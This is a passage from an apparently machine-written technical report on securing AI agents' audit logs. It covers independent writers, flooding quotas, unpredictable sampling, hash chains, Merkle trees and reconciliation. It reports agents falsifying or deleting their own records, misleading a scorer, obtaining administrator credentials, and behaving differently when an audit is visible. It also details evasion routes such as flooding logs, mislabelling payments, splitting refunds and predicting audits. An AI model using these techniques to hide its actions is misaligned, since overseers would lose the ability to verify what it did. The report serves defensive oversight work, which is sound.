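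| Ghosh's pilot | The transcript was editable, and a script showed that a rewrite could hide calls | None of 40 runs | No tampering to explain |

The evidence is strongest that AI agents are able to alter or delete their own records. The evidence about their tendency to do so supports only the conclusion that some agents try to falsify their records when they expect to gain from it, and that others don't. It doesn't provide a rate that a firm could apply to its own agents. One incident provides good evidence of intent to mislead an automated scorer, but none of this evidence establishes that agents have altered records to deceive human auditors.

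The Hugging Face agents also worked under unusual conditions. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. They were attempting hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and had found hundreds of other agents to work with. Ghosh's conditions were unusual in other ways. The agents worked alone on short coding puzzles and had no network access.

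A refund agent has an easier job and fewer hacking tools than the Hugging Face agents, so it is probably less likely to tamper with its records. But ordinary work can create similar pressures. A customer may demand a refund that the policy forbids, and the firm may judge the agent by its log. Asymmetric's cases also began with routine research, although OpenAI may have been testing the agents at the time.

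### Keeping a copy beyond the agent's reach

A second copy of the mandatory records would cost about $418 a year at the CloudWatch prices used earlier, which is cheap enough that the firm doesn't need to know how often its agents would tamper with them. It would also protect against crashes and careless employees. The only copy of a mandatory record must therefore never be one that the agent can write to or delete.

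*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly recommends that the harness keep the audit log and any active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. One reason is that the agent can change its environment and its long-term memory. Another is that records can be lost without tampering. When the harness rolls a session back to an earlier point, it removes the history after that point, including any audit records stored there. The approvals also need protection because an agent that could edit them could authorize its own refunds.

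A record store is separate only if the agent can't obtain access to it. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face agents a package repository for installing software, and some later obtained administrator credentials for it. A firm should consider what an agent could reach with stolen credentials as well as what its current permissions allow. A second server that shares an administrator password with the first provides little protection.

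Nor is it enough to copy the harness's log to a safe place, because a false entry will still be false in the copy. For each mandatory record, the firm needs an independent writer that observes the event itself:

| Mandatory record | Copy the agent might influence | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization decision | The harness's note that the refund had approval | The policy layer's own log, on another server |
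| Tool call with arguments | The call as it appears in the transcript | The request as it reached a gateway in front of the payment system |
| Result | The result as the harness received it | The payment provider's ledger |

The gateway should hold the payment credentials, so an agent can't pay a refund without going through it. If the transcript shows a $40 refund but the gateway received a request for $400, the firm knows one of the records is wrong and can check the provider's ledger.

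METR used a comparison of this kind to test its transcripts. It took 100 random messages from the agents' board, searched the transcripts for the actions that had written them, and estimated from this that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But the agents could also write to the board, and by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, they had administrator access to the system hosting it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. The payment provider's ledger would be a better check for the firm, because the firm's agents can add to it only by making real payments.

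The operator can usually still alter or delete a record that has been moved out of the agent's reach. Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders have to take the researchers' word that the signing keys stayed on the host. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator will need some evidence held by another party.

The firm can also reduce the motive to tamper by not scoring its agents on records they can write to. If it ranks refund agents by the number of errors in their own logs, an agent can improve its rank by leaving errors out. The firm could avoid this by counting reversed payments in the provider's ledger instead.

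## Records lost on purpose through flooding, mislabelling and predictable sampling

An independent writer protects a record only if the record reaches storage and the operator keeps it. The agent, a customer who manipulates it, or an intruder may be unable to edit the log but still able to get evidence discarded under the operator's own rules. The defences against all three are mostly the same.

Accidents lose records regardless of what they contain, so a rule that works against accidents can fail when someone chooses which records to lose. Suppose the firm's pipeline drops every new record for 14 minutes a day. A refund made at a random time has about a 1% chance of going unrecorded, but one timed to fall within those 14 minutes is certain to go unrecorded, even though the firm's average loss rate is still about 1%.

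### Flooding

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied "super producers", processes that generate audit events faster than the auditing framework can handle them. In the Linux frameworks they examined, one central program, the collector, takes events from every process on the machine and treats them all alike. An attacker can flood the collector without administrator rights, and possibly without breaking in, because enough requests to a complicated web application can turn it into a super producer.

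The operator then has to either give the collector a fixed share of processor time and lose events, including those of other processes, or let it take as much as it needs and slow every other program. Limiting the flooding application's processor time doesn't solve this, because the collector's extra work doesn't count towards that limit.

On 32-core machines, a flood made the commercial framework Sysdig drop more than 98% of events and another framework, LTTng, drop 60–72%. Linux's own audit function dropped nearly all events once the flood reached 1% of its top speed. The researchers then ran two web applications on one server, flooded one and broke into the other. They counted a break-in as hidden if the framework recorded nothing about the intruder's connection.

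| Framework | Hidden break-ins, default settings | Hidden break-ins, separate processor limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 120 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| LTTng | 107 of 120 | 107 of 120 |
| Linux Audit | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Frameworks designed to keep every event slowed other applications by up to 59.1% on average. In one test with separate processor limits, an application unrelated to the flood lost 83.7% of its performance.

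Larger buffers didn't help much. With the largest buffers the 32-core physical machine could support, Sysdig still dropped 88% of events and LTTng 52%. Removing redundant events first didn't help either. Causality-preserving reduction, which suits stored logs well, could process about 2,000 events a second per core, while a super producer easily generated 100,000 a second, so the monitored applications had to wait for the reduction to catch up.

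### Making each producer pay for its own records

Jiang and colleagues' remedy for flooding is NODROP, a framework that gives each thread (a sequence of instructions running within a process) its own buffer for records. When the buffer fills, the thread pauses its normal work and uses its own processor time to process those records, so a flood slows down the threads that produce it.

In the tests, NODROP dropped no events and recorded all 120 break-ins. Three other applications ran 4.0% slower on average, however heavy the flood. Compared with no auditing, NODROP's overhead averaged 6.58%, which was lower than Sysdig's, but it was 19–31% on a benchmark that handles many files, even without a flood. The developers ran these tests themselves, on operating-system events rather than agents' records.

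A system can keep every event and still lose some of its content. NODROP shortens any parameter longer than 80 bytes, as Sysdig does. An email's list of recipients can easily be longer than that, so an operator who borrows the design should exempt the fields an auditor needs.

Reserving capacity for mandatory records stops debug lines from crowding them out, but it doesn't stop one agent's mandatory records from crowding out another's. Suppose one of 100 agents runs a script that looks up 4,000 orders a second. Each lookup produces three mandatory records, so the script produces 12,000 a second, three times what the firm's pipeline can send. A shared queue would lose about two-thirds of all mandatory records, including those from the other 99 agents. If the losses were independent, all three records would survive for only about 4% of those agents' actions.

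A quota for each agent prevents this. The firm could guarantee each agent 40 mandatory records a second, which adds up to the pipeline's full capacity of 4,000, and let disposable records use any spare capacity. An agent normally produces about one mandatory record every three seconds, so the quota wouldn't affect ordinary work. The agent with the script would slow to about 13 lookups a second, and the other agents would lose no records.

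Several details decide whether the quota works:

- When an agent reaches its quota, the harness must make it wait. If the harness dropped the excess records instead, the agent could hide a refund among its own lookups.
- Any agents that an agent launches must share its quota. Jiang and colleagues reject simple rate limits partly because an attacker can spread a flood over several processes, each below the limit.
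- Agents also need separate shares of disk space and of the log server's processor time, since a separate buffer is of little use if everything behind it is shared.
- Customers need limits too, because a person who opens thousands of chats can make well-behaved agents produce the flood.

### Failing closed gives an attacker an off switch

If refunds stop whenever the harness can't save their records, anyone who can overload the logging can stop refunds without hiding anything or having access to the payment system. In the example, the script's excess records would fill the firm's 60 GB local disk in about three hours, even with the log server working normally. Every agent would then have to stop paying refunds because of one agent's actions.

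Failing open would let an attacker flood the log and then take a refund that nobody can trace. With separate quotas and disk space, the firm can keep failing closed and stop only the agent or customer responsible for the flood. An outage of the log server can still stop everyone, but one agent can no longer do so by filling the disk.

The firm also needs to limit how many actions it allows without a record. It lets accounts be frozen during a suspected fraud even when logging fails, so an attacker could cause a logging failure and then freeze thousands of customers' accounts. The firm could allow, say, 20 unrecorded freezes an hour and require a person's approval for any more.

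### Who decides that a record is mandatory

So far, the component that creates a record has assigned its class. This is dangerous if the agent can influence that component. The agent could label a payment as a debug line, and the operator's own rules would then delete the record.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a similar problem. A model reports how much each of several factors influenced its answer, and an auditor with a limited number of checks allocates them in proportion to the reported influence. With one check and reported values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the factors have a 60%, 40% and 0% chance of being checked. The model can therefore avoid a check on any factor by reporting that it had no influence. Giving the model a bonus for each factor it reports creates the opposite problem, because the model can then gain by exaggerating factors that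 had no influence.

Records can also be wrongly classed as either droppable or mandatory. An agent that marks every record as mandatory uses up the capacity reserved for mandatory records, which is another form of flooding. Leaving the class blank has the same effect if the firm treats unclassified records as mandatory. The firm should keep that default but count unclassified records against the agent's quota and alert staff if there are many.

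A gateway outside the agent's control can classify records by the type of action requested. If a request would move money, its record is mandatory, however the agent labels it.

| Who assigns the class | Basis | How a record could get the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own description of the action | It describes a payment as routine |
| The harness, on the agent's machine | The name of the tool | The agent alters the harness or acts through a general-purpose tool |
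| A gateway the agent can't alter | The request received and a fixed list of action types | One type covers both harmless and consequential actions |
| A separate model | Its reading of the record | Text in the record misleads it |

The gateway is the best place to classify records of actions with outside effects, but the firm needs to write the gateway's list of tools carefully. If a tool called "update order" can change either a delivery note or the bank account for a refund, the firm should make the record of every use mandatory or split the tool in two. Records of events inside the harness, such as reasoning traces and changes to the agent's memory, don't pass through the gateway. The firm can classify those by record type in a configuration file that the agent can't change.

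Using a second agent to check the labels may add little. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by their independence. In its example of an agent that checks purchases, an audit that relies on the agent's own account gets a grade of 0, and so does one in which an internal audit team uses a second agent with the same model family and data connections. People reviewing an agent's code also tend to accept the explanation the agent attaches to it, according to an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, reported in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Staff who review records should therefore see the gateway's class and, preferably, see the request before the agent's comments on it.

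### Sampling rules that an agent can predict

The firm's sampling plan keeps full traces for refunds above $500, refusals and failures, plus a random 1% of the rest. Who knows the plan doesn't matter for accidents, but an agent or customer trying to avoid attention can stay under the $500 threshold by splitting a $1,200 refund into three of $400. The firm can close that gap by applying the threshold to the total refunded to the same customer or bank account over a week.

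An agent can predict whether the 1% sample will include a trace if it knows the trace's identifier and the sampler's threshold. The firm's sampler compares part of the identifier with that fixed threshold, so the agent can work out the result before it acts, even though the selection is random from the firm's point of view.

### When rare random audits deter misconduct

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model this situation as economists model crime and punishment. The provider chooses how likely each kind of check is, how large the penalties are and what the agent's training rewards. The agent, which understands these rules, chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one. If it chooses the unauthorized one, it also chooses how much effort to put into concealing it, for example by rewriting its command history or working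 through a part of the system with less logging.

In the standard economic theory, an expected penalty larger than the gain deters misconduct, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough. Concealment complicates this because more frequent audits make violations less attractive but also make concealment more worthwhile for any agent that still intends to violate.

In this illustrative example, the penalty is 20 points. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time and a concealed one 20% of the time. An agent loses 2 points by concealing a violation. One agent would gain 2 points from a violation and the other would gain 10.

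| | Audits of 10% of actions | Audits of 20% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would gain 2 | Violates openly; 9% chance of detection | Does not violate |
| Agent that would gain 10 | Violates openly; 9% chance of detection | Violates and conceals; 4% chance of detection |

Concealment reduces the expected penalty by only 1.4 points at the lower audit rate, less than the agent gives up to conceal, but by 2.8 points at the higher rate, which makes it worthwhile. Doubling the audits therefore stops the agent with little to gain, but the other agent starts concealing its violations and its chance of detection falls by more than half. A firm that counted only detected violations would see a large improvement and might miss that the remaining ones were harder to find.

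The audit rate needed to deter an agent can be written in simplified form as

*a* = the largest value of (*g* − *c*) ÷ (*d* × *S*) across all ways of concealing the violation

where

- *g* is the agent's gain over the authorized action;
- *c* is what the concealment costs the agent;
- *d* is the probability that an audit still detects the violation;
- *S* is the penalty.

For the agent that would gain 10 points, the required audit rate is 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11, divided by the penalty if it violates openly, and 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 divided by the penalty if it conceals the violation. Auditing 4% of actions is therefore enough with a penalty of 1,000 points, and 0.4% is enough with a penalty of 10,000.

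If the agent can erase the evidence completely for 4 points, *d* is zero and the agent still gains 6 points, however often the provider audits and however large the penalty is. Gans and Holden find that rare audits deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold: the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn before it acts which actions the provider will audit, and the provider can raise the penalty above the loss of the task's reward.

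The second condition matters most when audits are rare. Suppose the agent can give up 1 point to learn whether its next action will be audited, and then violates only when it won't be. At an audit rate of 1%, it gains an average of 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 points. The provider would have to audit 90% of actions to remove this gain. The large penalties that otherwise make rare audits sufficient don't help here, because the agent is never penalized.

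The third condition is a problem for the firm, because it buys its model and doesn't set the rewards used in training. Suppose an agent gains nothing by stopping, loses nothing by trying to cheat, and faces no penalty worse than losing the credit for the task. Cheating is then never worse for the agent than stopping, and it is better unless detection is certain. Gans and Holden argue that the agents faced these incentives before the Hugging Face break-in. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, and the scorer gave no credit for stopping. The agents expected nothing worse than disqualification, which could not deter those that thought they were already disqualified.

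Giving agents credit for stopping reduces what they gain by cheating, and the firm may be able to do this. If it scores its refund agents, it can count "I can't resolve this within the policy" as a good outcome when it is true. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a separate mathematical model. When a task has no honest solution and concealment takes little effort, penalties deter concealed cheating only if detection is nearly certain, but if honest reports of failure earn a reward, concealment is not always the better option.

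Both models are theoretical, and neither provides an audit rate the firm could adopt. Gans and Holden assume that the agent understands the odds and responds to them, and they acknowledge that a formal penalty may not change an AI agent's preferences. The firm should treat random audits mainly as a way to find violations, and any deterrence as a bonus.

### Selecting after the action

Two of the three conditions concern the logging pipeline. Together they mean that nobody who can influence an action should be able to learn whether the firm will audit it until the action is over, and that the evidence must survive until the firm chooses what to audit. Both are needed, because keeping every snapshot for a month helps little if the agent knows which ones the firm will read, and choosing secretly is useless if the snapshots are already gone.

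The simplest way to follow the rule is to draw the sample after the tasks are finished. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) recommends this wherever an audit after the fact can measure the same thing. In the paper's simulation, an agent knew in advance which 20% of its tasks the operator would audit. It attempted a violation in 79.2% of tasks, but the rate estimated from the audits was zero. Auditing more tasks doesn't fix this estimate, because the agent can behave well in those tasks too. In a test with a real model, GPT-4.1 mini followed planted instructions to misbehave only when it saw no audit notice. The paper did not show that a model would do this unprompted, but Anthropic also warns that models may behave differently when they recognize an evaluation.

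The firm can keep the convenience of its current scheme by combining each trace identifier with a secret key before comparing it with the threshold. Components that hold the key will still select the same traces, but the agent can't calculate which ones. The key has to stay on the log server's side, out of the harness. The firm should still fix and publish the sampling rate and rule in advance, since only the result of each draw needs to be secret.

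Some checks have to happen before an action takes effect, such as a person's review of a random sample of refunds. The gateway should decide at random whether to select each refund after the agent has submitted a request it can no longer change. The delay may reveal that the firm selected this refund, so the gateway should make a new random choice for the next one.

A trace selected for audit that has missing records should count as a failed audit until someone explains the gap. If the firm replaced it with another trace, an agent could pass by making its own records disappear. Zhu and colleagues apply the same principle to episodes that exceed a set limit, counting them as violations instead of excluding them.

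### Whether these measures cancel the savings from sampling

The firm has to deliver every snapshot and hold it until the draw, even though sampling was supposed to spare it from handling every record. This would be a fair objection if the firm sent everything to CloudWatch first, because it would pay nearly $22,000 a year for ingestion and sampling would save only part of the $3,154 storage bill.

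The firm can instead send disposable records to a temporary store that the agent can't reach, draw the sample at the end of the day, send only the selected traces to CloudWatch and delete the rest. The store would hold at most 118 GB, which would cost about $42 a year at CloudWatch's storage rate of $0.03 per gigabyte per month, plus the machine and the staff time to run it. The privacy risk also stays small. If the expected harm from theft is proportional to the amount of data held, keeping a single day of snapshots adds about $137 a year in expected harm, compared with $50,000 for keeping a full year of them.

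Sampling still saves money on reading, which can cost far more than storage. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on its analysis of the Hugging Face incident, or about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although the work also covered the agents' message board. Checking a refund takes much less reading. But even at five cents a task, the firm would pay $10,000 a day for an AI reviewer to read all 200,000 tasks, compared with $100 for a random 1%.

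Some companies review almost everything automatically. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says a model reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes, while people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. Reviewing everything removes the need to keep secret which records will be checked, but the evidence still has to survive the 30-minute delay, and people can read only a small sample of what the model reviewed.

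The objection is strongest for firms with much larger volumes or slow network links, which could spend more on moving every snapshot off the agent's machine than on storing it. Such a firm could send hashes of all its snapshots immediately and leave the snapshots on the machine until the draw. The hashes would let the firm detect later changes to a snapshot, but they wouldn't stop an agent from deleting it. The firm should therefore do this only for low-risk actions and send the snapshots for payments and outside emails immediately.

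## Detecting altered and missing records

Cryptography is much better suited to checking whether a log has been altered than whether it is complete. A program can detect an edit to a protected record in seconds, but an action that nobody recorded leaves nothing in the log to check.

### A hash chain on four records

A hash chain uses hashes to tie each record to all the records before it. It works because, in practice, nobody can find two texts with the same hash. Suppose a log contains four refunds:

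1. $40 to account A
2. $900 to account B
3. $25 to account C
4. $60 to account D

With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text, the log server calculates

h₁ = H(record 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ record 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ record 3)

h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ record 4)

and stores each value next to its record. An auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results. If someone has changed $900 to $90, the auditor's h₂ differs from the stored one. If the culprit has replaced h₂ as well, the mismatch moves to h₃, which depends on the old h₂.

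The culprit can avoid any mismatch by recalculating every later value, which is quick and needs no secret. A digital signature on h₄ stops anyone without the signing key from doing this, but not the operator or an agent that has stolen the key.

| What happens to the log | What the chain shows | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits, removes, inserts or reorders records and leaves the later hashes alone | A mismatch | Nothing else needed |
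| Someone with the key edits record 2, recalculates h₂ to h₄ and signs again | No mismatch | A copy of the old h₄ held by another party |
| Someone cuts off record 4, and the signature covers each hash separately | No mismatch | A closing record, a heartbeat or an outside copy of h₄ |
| The harness never writes record 2 | No mismatch | An independent writer |
| The harness writes a false record 2 | No mismatch | An independent writer |

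### Keys that change after every record

Mandatory records may wait for up to 30 days in the firm's local queue during an outage, and an intruder could take over the machine that holds them. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect records in this position with a key that changes after each one. The logging machine and a trusted server start with the same secret key, A₁. For each record *j*, the machine:

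1. adds the record to the hash chain, which gives h*ⱼ*;
2. uses the current key, A*ⱼ*, to calculate an authentication code for h*ⱼ*, which nobody can produce without that key;
3. hashes A*ⱼ* to get the next key and permanently erases A*ⱼ*.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in after the fourth record finds only A₅ and can't forge codes for the first four. The trusted server can recalculate every key from A₁ and check the whole log. When the machine finishes a log, it writes a closing record and erases the last key. An intruder who then deletes the end of the log also deletes the closing record, and can't forge a new one earlier in the log.

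The scheme doesn't protect records written after the takeover. The intruder has the current key by then and can keep writing normal entries while leaving out its own actions. Schneier and Kelsey warn that it could even log a fake break-in hours after the real one. They note that the problem doesn't arise if the machine can send every record to the trusted server immediately, so the firm needs the changing keys mainly for records waiting in its local queue. If the operator runs the trusted server, it knows the first key, A₁, and can forge the entire log.

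### Short proofs from Merkle trees

To check one record in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor needs information about every record after it. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this could take 800 MB for a randomly chosen event. Their own design needs about 3 KB. It is based on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For the four refunds, L₁ to L₄ are the hashes of the individual records, and

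N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)

N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

R = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

Changing any record changes the root, R. To prove that the third refund is in the log, the operator gives the auditor record 3, L₄ and N₁₂. The auditor hashes the record to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get N₃₄, combines that with N₁₂, and checks that the result is R. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three refunds. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving that one record is among a day's 3 million mandatory records takes 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes.

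Crosby and Wallach's design also lets an operator prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same positions. In their tests, each proof took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, with a signature for each. The firm's agents produce only 400 mandatory records a second even during the refund rush, so computing power shouldn't rule out using a tree.

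### Checkpoints, heartbeats and write-once storage

A root protects the log from the operator only if someone else has a copy. The firm can regularly send an outside auditor a checkpoint, a signed message with the current root, the number of records and the time. The checkpoint reveals nothing about any customer. If the firm later alters the $900 refund or deletes records from the end of the log, it can't prove that the new tree is consistent with the checkpoint.

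The firm can still rewrite anything it has added since the last checkpoint. At the average rate, that is up to 125,000 mandatory records with hourly checkpoints, or about 2,100 with one a minute. The firm could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to a customer. Crosby and Wallach therefore want the parties who receive checkpoints to compare them, or the operator to publish them where everyone sees the same one. They also stress that checkpoints are useless unless somebody checks them. Auditors can check a random selection, but an operator who knows nobody will ever examine a particular checkpoint can alter the records it covers.

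Machines can also hold checkpoints for each other. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, machines write each other's latest chain values into their own logs, so an intruder rewriting one log has to alter several. This gives weaker protection than an outside auditor would if one operator controls all the machines.

**Heartbeats** are records that a harness writes at fixed intervals even when its agent is idle. Without them, a log that stops at 14:37 could mean the agent had nothing to do or someone had cut off the rest. If the harness writes a heartbeat every minute, the log server can raise an alert when the one for 14:38 fails to arrive. Each heartbeat should include the last sequence number and the latest chain value. With 100 agents, the firm would add 144,000 heartbeats a day to its 3 million mandatory records. Heartbeats reveal interruptions but not selective omissions, because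 an agent that controls the harness can keep sending them while leaving out the record of a refund.

These measures can't stop anyone from deleting a record. Schneier and Kelsey write that no cryptographic method can, and that prevention requires write-once media such as a writable CD or a paper printout. The locked cloud storage described earlier serves the same purpose. But write-once storage preserves false entries as well as true ones, and it protects records only if the storage system works correctly, as Crosby and Wallach point out in their slides. The firm should use locked storage to keep its records from being deleted, and outside checkpoints to show that they haven't changed.

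### Why no signature can prove that a log is complete

In State E of Zhao's email case, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check but lists only three of the four emails that the mail gateway delivered from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but the auditor can't blame the agent without knowing who sent it. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which client program sent each email.

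Zhao then proves that stronger protection for the agent's own log can't close this gap. The proof compares two worlds, meaning two possible histories of the same period:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | *a* and *b* | *a*, *b* and *c* |
| Grants | Valid for both | Valid for *a* and *b*, none for *c* |
| Emails in the agent's log | *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* |
| Signatures, hash chain and checkpoint | All verify | All verify |
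| Did every email have a grant? | Yes | No |

An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same entries in both worlds and so must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable". A checkpoint held by an outsider doesn't change this, because it summarizes the entries the agent submitted, and the agent never submitted one for *c*.

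The proof treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single party that may omit actions from the log but never invents them. This assumption is generous, since some of the Hugging Face agents falsified tool calls. Allowing for invented actions would not make the log more informative, because even more histories would fit the same entries. It would also make violations harder to prove, because an auditor could no longer treat the agent's own entry as proof that the agent had acted.

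One objection is that the proof requires a verdict that is right in every possible world, while professional auditors work with samples and tolerate immaterial errors. Zhao leaves both practices aside. An auditor who has inspected and tested the harness may reasonably believe that its log is almost complete. The inspection and tests support that belief, but the signatures do not, and the support is weakest when someone had a reason to hide an action.

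### Matching the log against an independent writer

Records from an independent writer let the auditor distinguish the two worlds. If the gateway records *c* as an email from this agent and a complete grant log has no grant for it, the auditor can conclude that the agent broke the policy, as in State C.

Reconciliation means checking the agent's log for each gateway entry, which reveals omissions, and checking the gateway's records for each log entry, which reveals actions that may never have happened.

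Suppose that in one hour, the gateway in front of the firm's payment system lists 2,000 refund requests and the agents' log lists 1,998. The totals suggest that two are missing from the log. Matching the requests individually by identifier, amount and account might produce 1,997 pairs, three requests found only in the gateway's list and one found only in the log. When a request is missing from the log, the harness may have lost the record, an agent may have bypassed the harness, or someone else may have used an agent's credentials. The record found only in the log may be false, or the request may have failed before it reached the gateway.

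Requests made close to the hour may appear in different hours in the two records, so the firm should allow a few minutes' overlap before it investigates a mismatch. Each gateway entry should also match only one log entry, or an agent could use one real refund to justify several false log entries.

Reconciliation can't reveal an action that bypasses both writers. If an agent sends a document through a personal webmail account, the gateway's log and the agent's log will still agree, because neither will include the email. Zhao accepts that even a full reconciliation can't rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. The firm can block all network traffic from the agents' machines that doesn't pass through the gateway, and it can check more distant records, such as the payment provider's ledger. Both measures make an unseen action less likely, but the firm has to test the network to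 prove that the block works, because the logs can't show it.

### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hash chain and an independent writer on the same false records. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made the harness falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a fabricated paragraph in which the model reported that every test had passed.

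A process outside the harness kept its own ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. One automatic check then looked for ledger entries missing from the harness's record, and another looked for passages in the record that were missing from the ledger.

The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it flagged none of the false records. The comparison with the ledger flagged all 28. The hash chain's failure was certain in advance, because a chain calculated over false text is still a valid chain. The ledger's perfect score was on an easy test in which the researchers already knew what was false, so its results on less familiar records are more informative:

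| Test | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records in five formats, from runs with a second company's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exceptions chosen beforehand |
| Records from runs with a third company's model, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exceptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model. The difference between 1 and 37 false alarms shows how much the method depends on knowing how each harness behaves. The second test is stronger evidence because the researchers could not adjust the rules to fit its results.

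Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record got past the original check. The researchers then changed the check so that each ledger entry could support only one passage. The revised check caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

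The ledger also exposed an accidental fault in SWE-agent, another coding harness, which accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from its records: 21 for this reason, 14 because the harness rejected one of the call's arguments, and 2 for unknown reasons. The gaps affected 19 of the runs, yet each record looked complete. An operator therefore needs an independent writer even if it trusts its agents.

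Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Of three AI models that read altered and unaltered records, one spotted 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones. Another spotted 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. Three people read each record and decided by majority vote. They spotted 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones.

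What an independent writer can detect also depends on where it records. In 11 of 14 further runs, a test failed and the harness changed the result to a pass before showing it to the model. The messages in the ledger then contained the same false result as the harness's record. But the ledger had also recorded the test program's exit code, a number that showed the test had failed, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs.

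An operator could rewrite the ledger too. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the test with fixed rules, and every one matched the ledger exactly. A firm with a zero-retention contract cannot run this check.

The experiment covered five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, so it doesn't show how well the text-matching rules would work on a customer service agent. The ledger also has to hold slightly more data than the records it checks. Duplicating the firm's context snapshots this way would add more than 100 GB a day, but independent copies of the three mandatory records would add only about 2 GB.

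### Deleting records without making it look like tampering

The firm deletes most of its records deliberately. If all 45 records of each action are in one hash chain, deleting the debug lines removes 40 million links from each day's chain. An auditor can't tell these gaps from tampering, and the firm's staff will soon ignore warnings about gaps.

The simplest remedy is to keep a separate chain for each class of record and each deletion date. The firm can then delete a whole day's debug chain without affecting the chain of mandatory records. Trace identifiers still link the records of one refund across the chains, and the tool-call record can include the snapshot's hash to show which snapshot the agent used.

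**Retained hashes** help when the firm deletes only some of the records in a chain, as it does when it samples traces or locks the snapshots of disputed refunds. The firm deletes a record's content but keeps its hash, so an auditor can still recalculate the root of a Merkle tree. A hash chain can work the same way if each link uses a record's hash instead of the record itself.

Keeping a 32-byte hash for each of the day's 42 million disposable records would take up 1.3 GB, well over half the volume of the mandatory records. If the firm hashes the 40 debug lines of each action together, it needs only three hashes per action, or 96 MB a day.

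Short content, such as an account number, needs more protection because someone could discover it by hashing guesses until one matches the stored hash. The harness can prevent this by generating a long random number, called a salt, for each record and hashing it together with the content. Once the firm deletes both the content and the salt, nobody can test a guess, but the firm can no longer check a copy that a customer produces later. So the firm could delete the content of an email first, keep the salt in a restricted store for as long as a dispute is likely, and then delete the salt.

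Finally, the firm needs a **deletion record** for everything it deletes. This is a mandatory record that states:

- which records the firm deleted, by position in the log;
- the rule and the version of it that the firm applied;
- when the deletion happened, and which program or person carried it out;
- whether the firm checked for locks and legal holds.

One deletion record can cover a whole day's debug lines. The log must contain the text of the rule that allows the deletion, under a checkpoint older than the deletion, so that the firm can't invent a rule afterwards. The firm must also keep the type, class and date of each deleted record, or an auditor can't tell whether the rule applied to it. It should store these details in a short header, separate from the content.

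For large deletions, Crosby and Wallach describe a more compact proof called safe deletion. Each record in the tree has an attribute, such as a refund's amount, and each hash higher up carries a combined attribute for everything below it, such as the largest amount. If the largest of a branch's 1,000 refunds is $310, the firm can delete the entire branch except the hash and attribute at its top, and an auditor can still see that the firm deleted no refund above $500. When the researchers deleted 98% of a log of 4 million events this way, they could also discard 95% of the tree.

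Deletion is safe only if whoever writes a record states its attribute correctly, so the gateway should supply the refund's amount. The firm must choose the attributes when it starts the log. Before deleting a branch, it must also finish any audit that relies on checkpoints within that branch, because it can't produce the proofs afterwards.

### A four-leaf tree with one deletion

Suppose the firm puts four records of one refund in a Merkle tree: the authorization decision (1), the tool call (2), the context snapshot (3) and the result (4). Each has a header, some content and its own salt. The hash of each record, called a leaf, takes two steps:

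c*ᵢ* = H(salt*ᵢ* ‖ content*ᵢ*)

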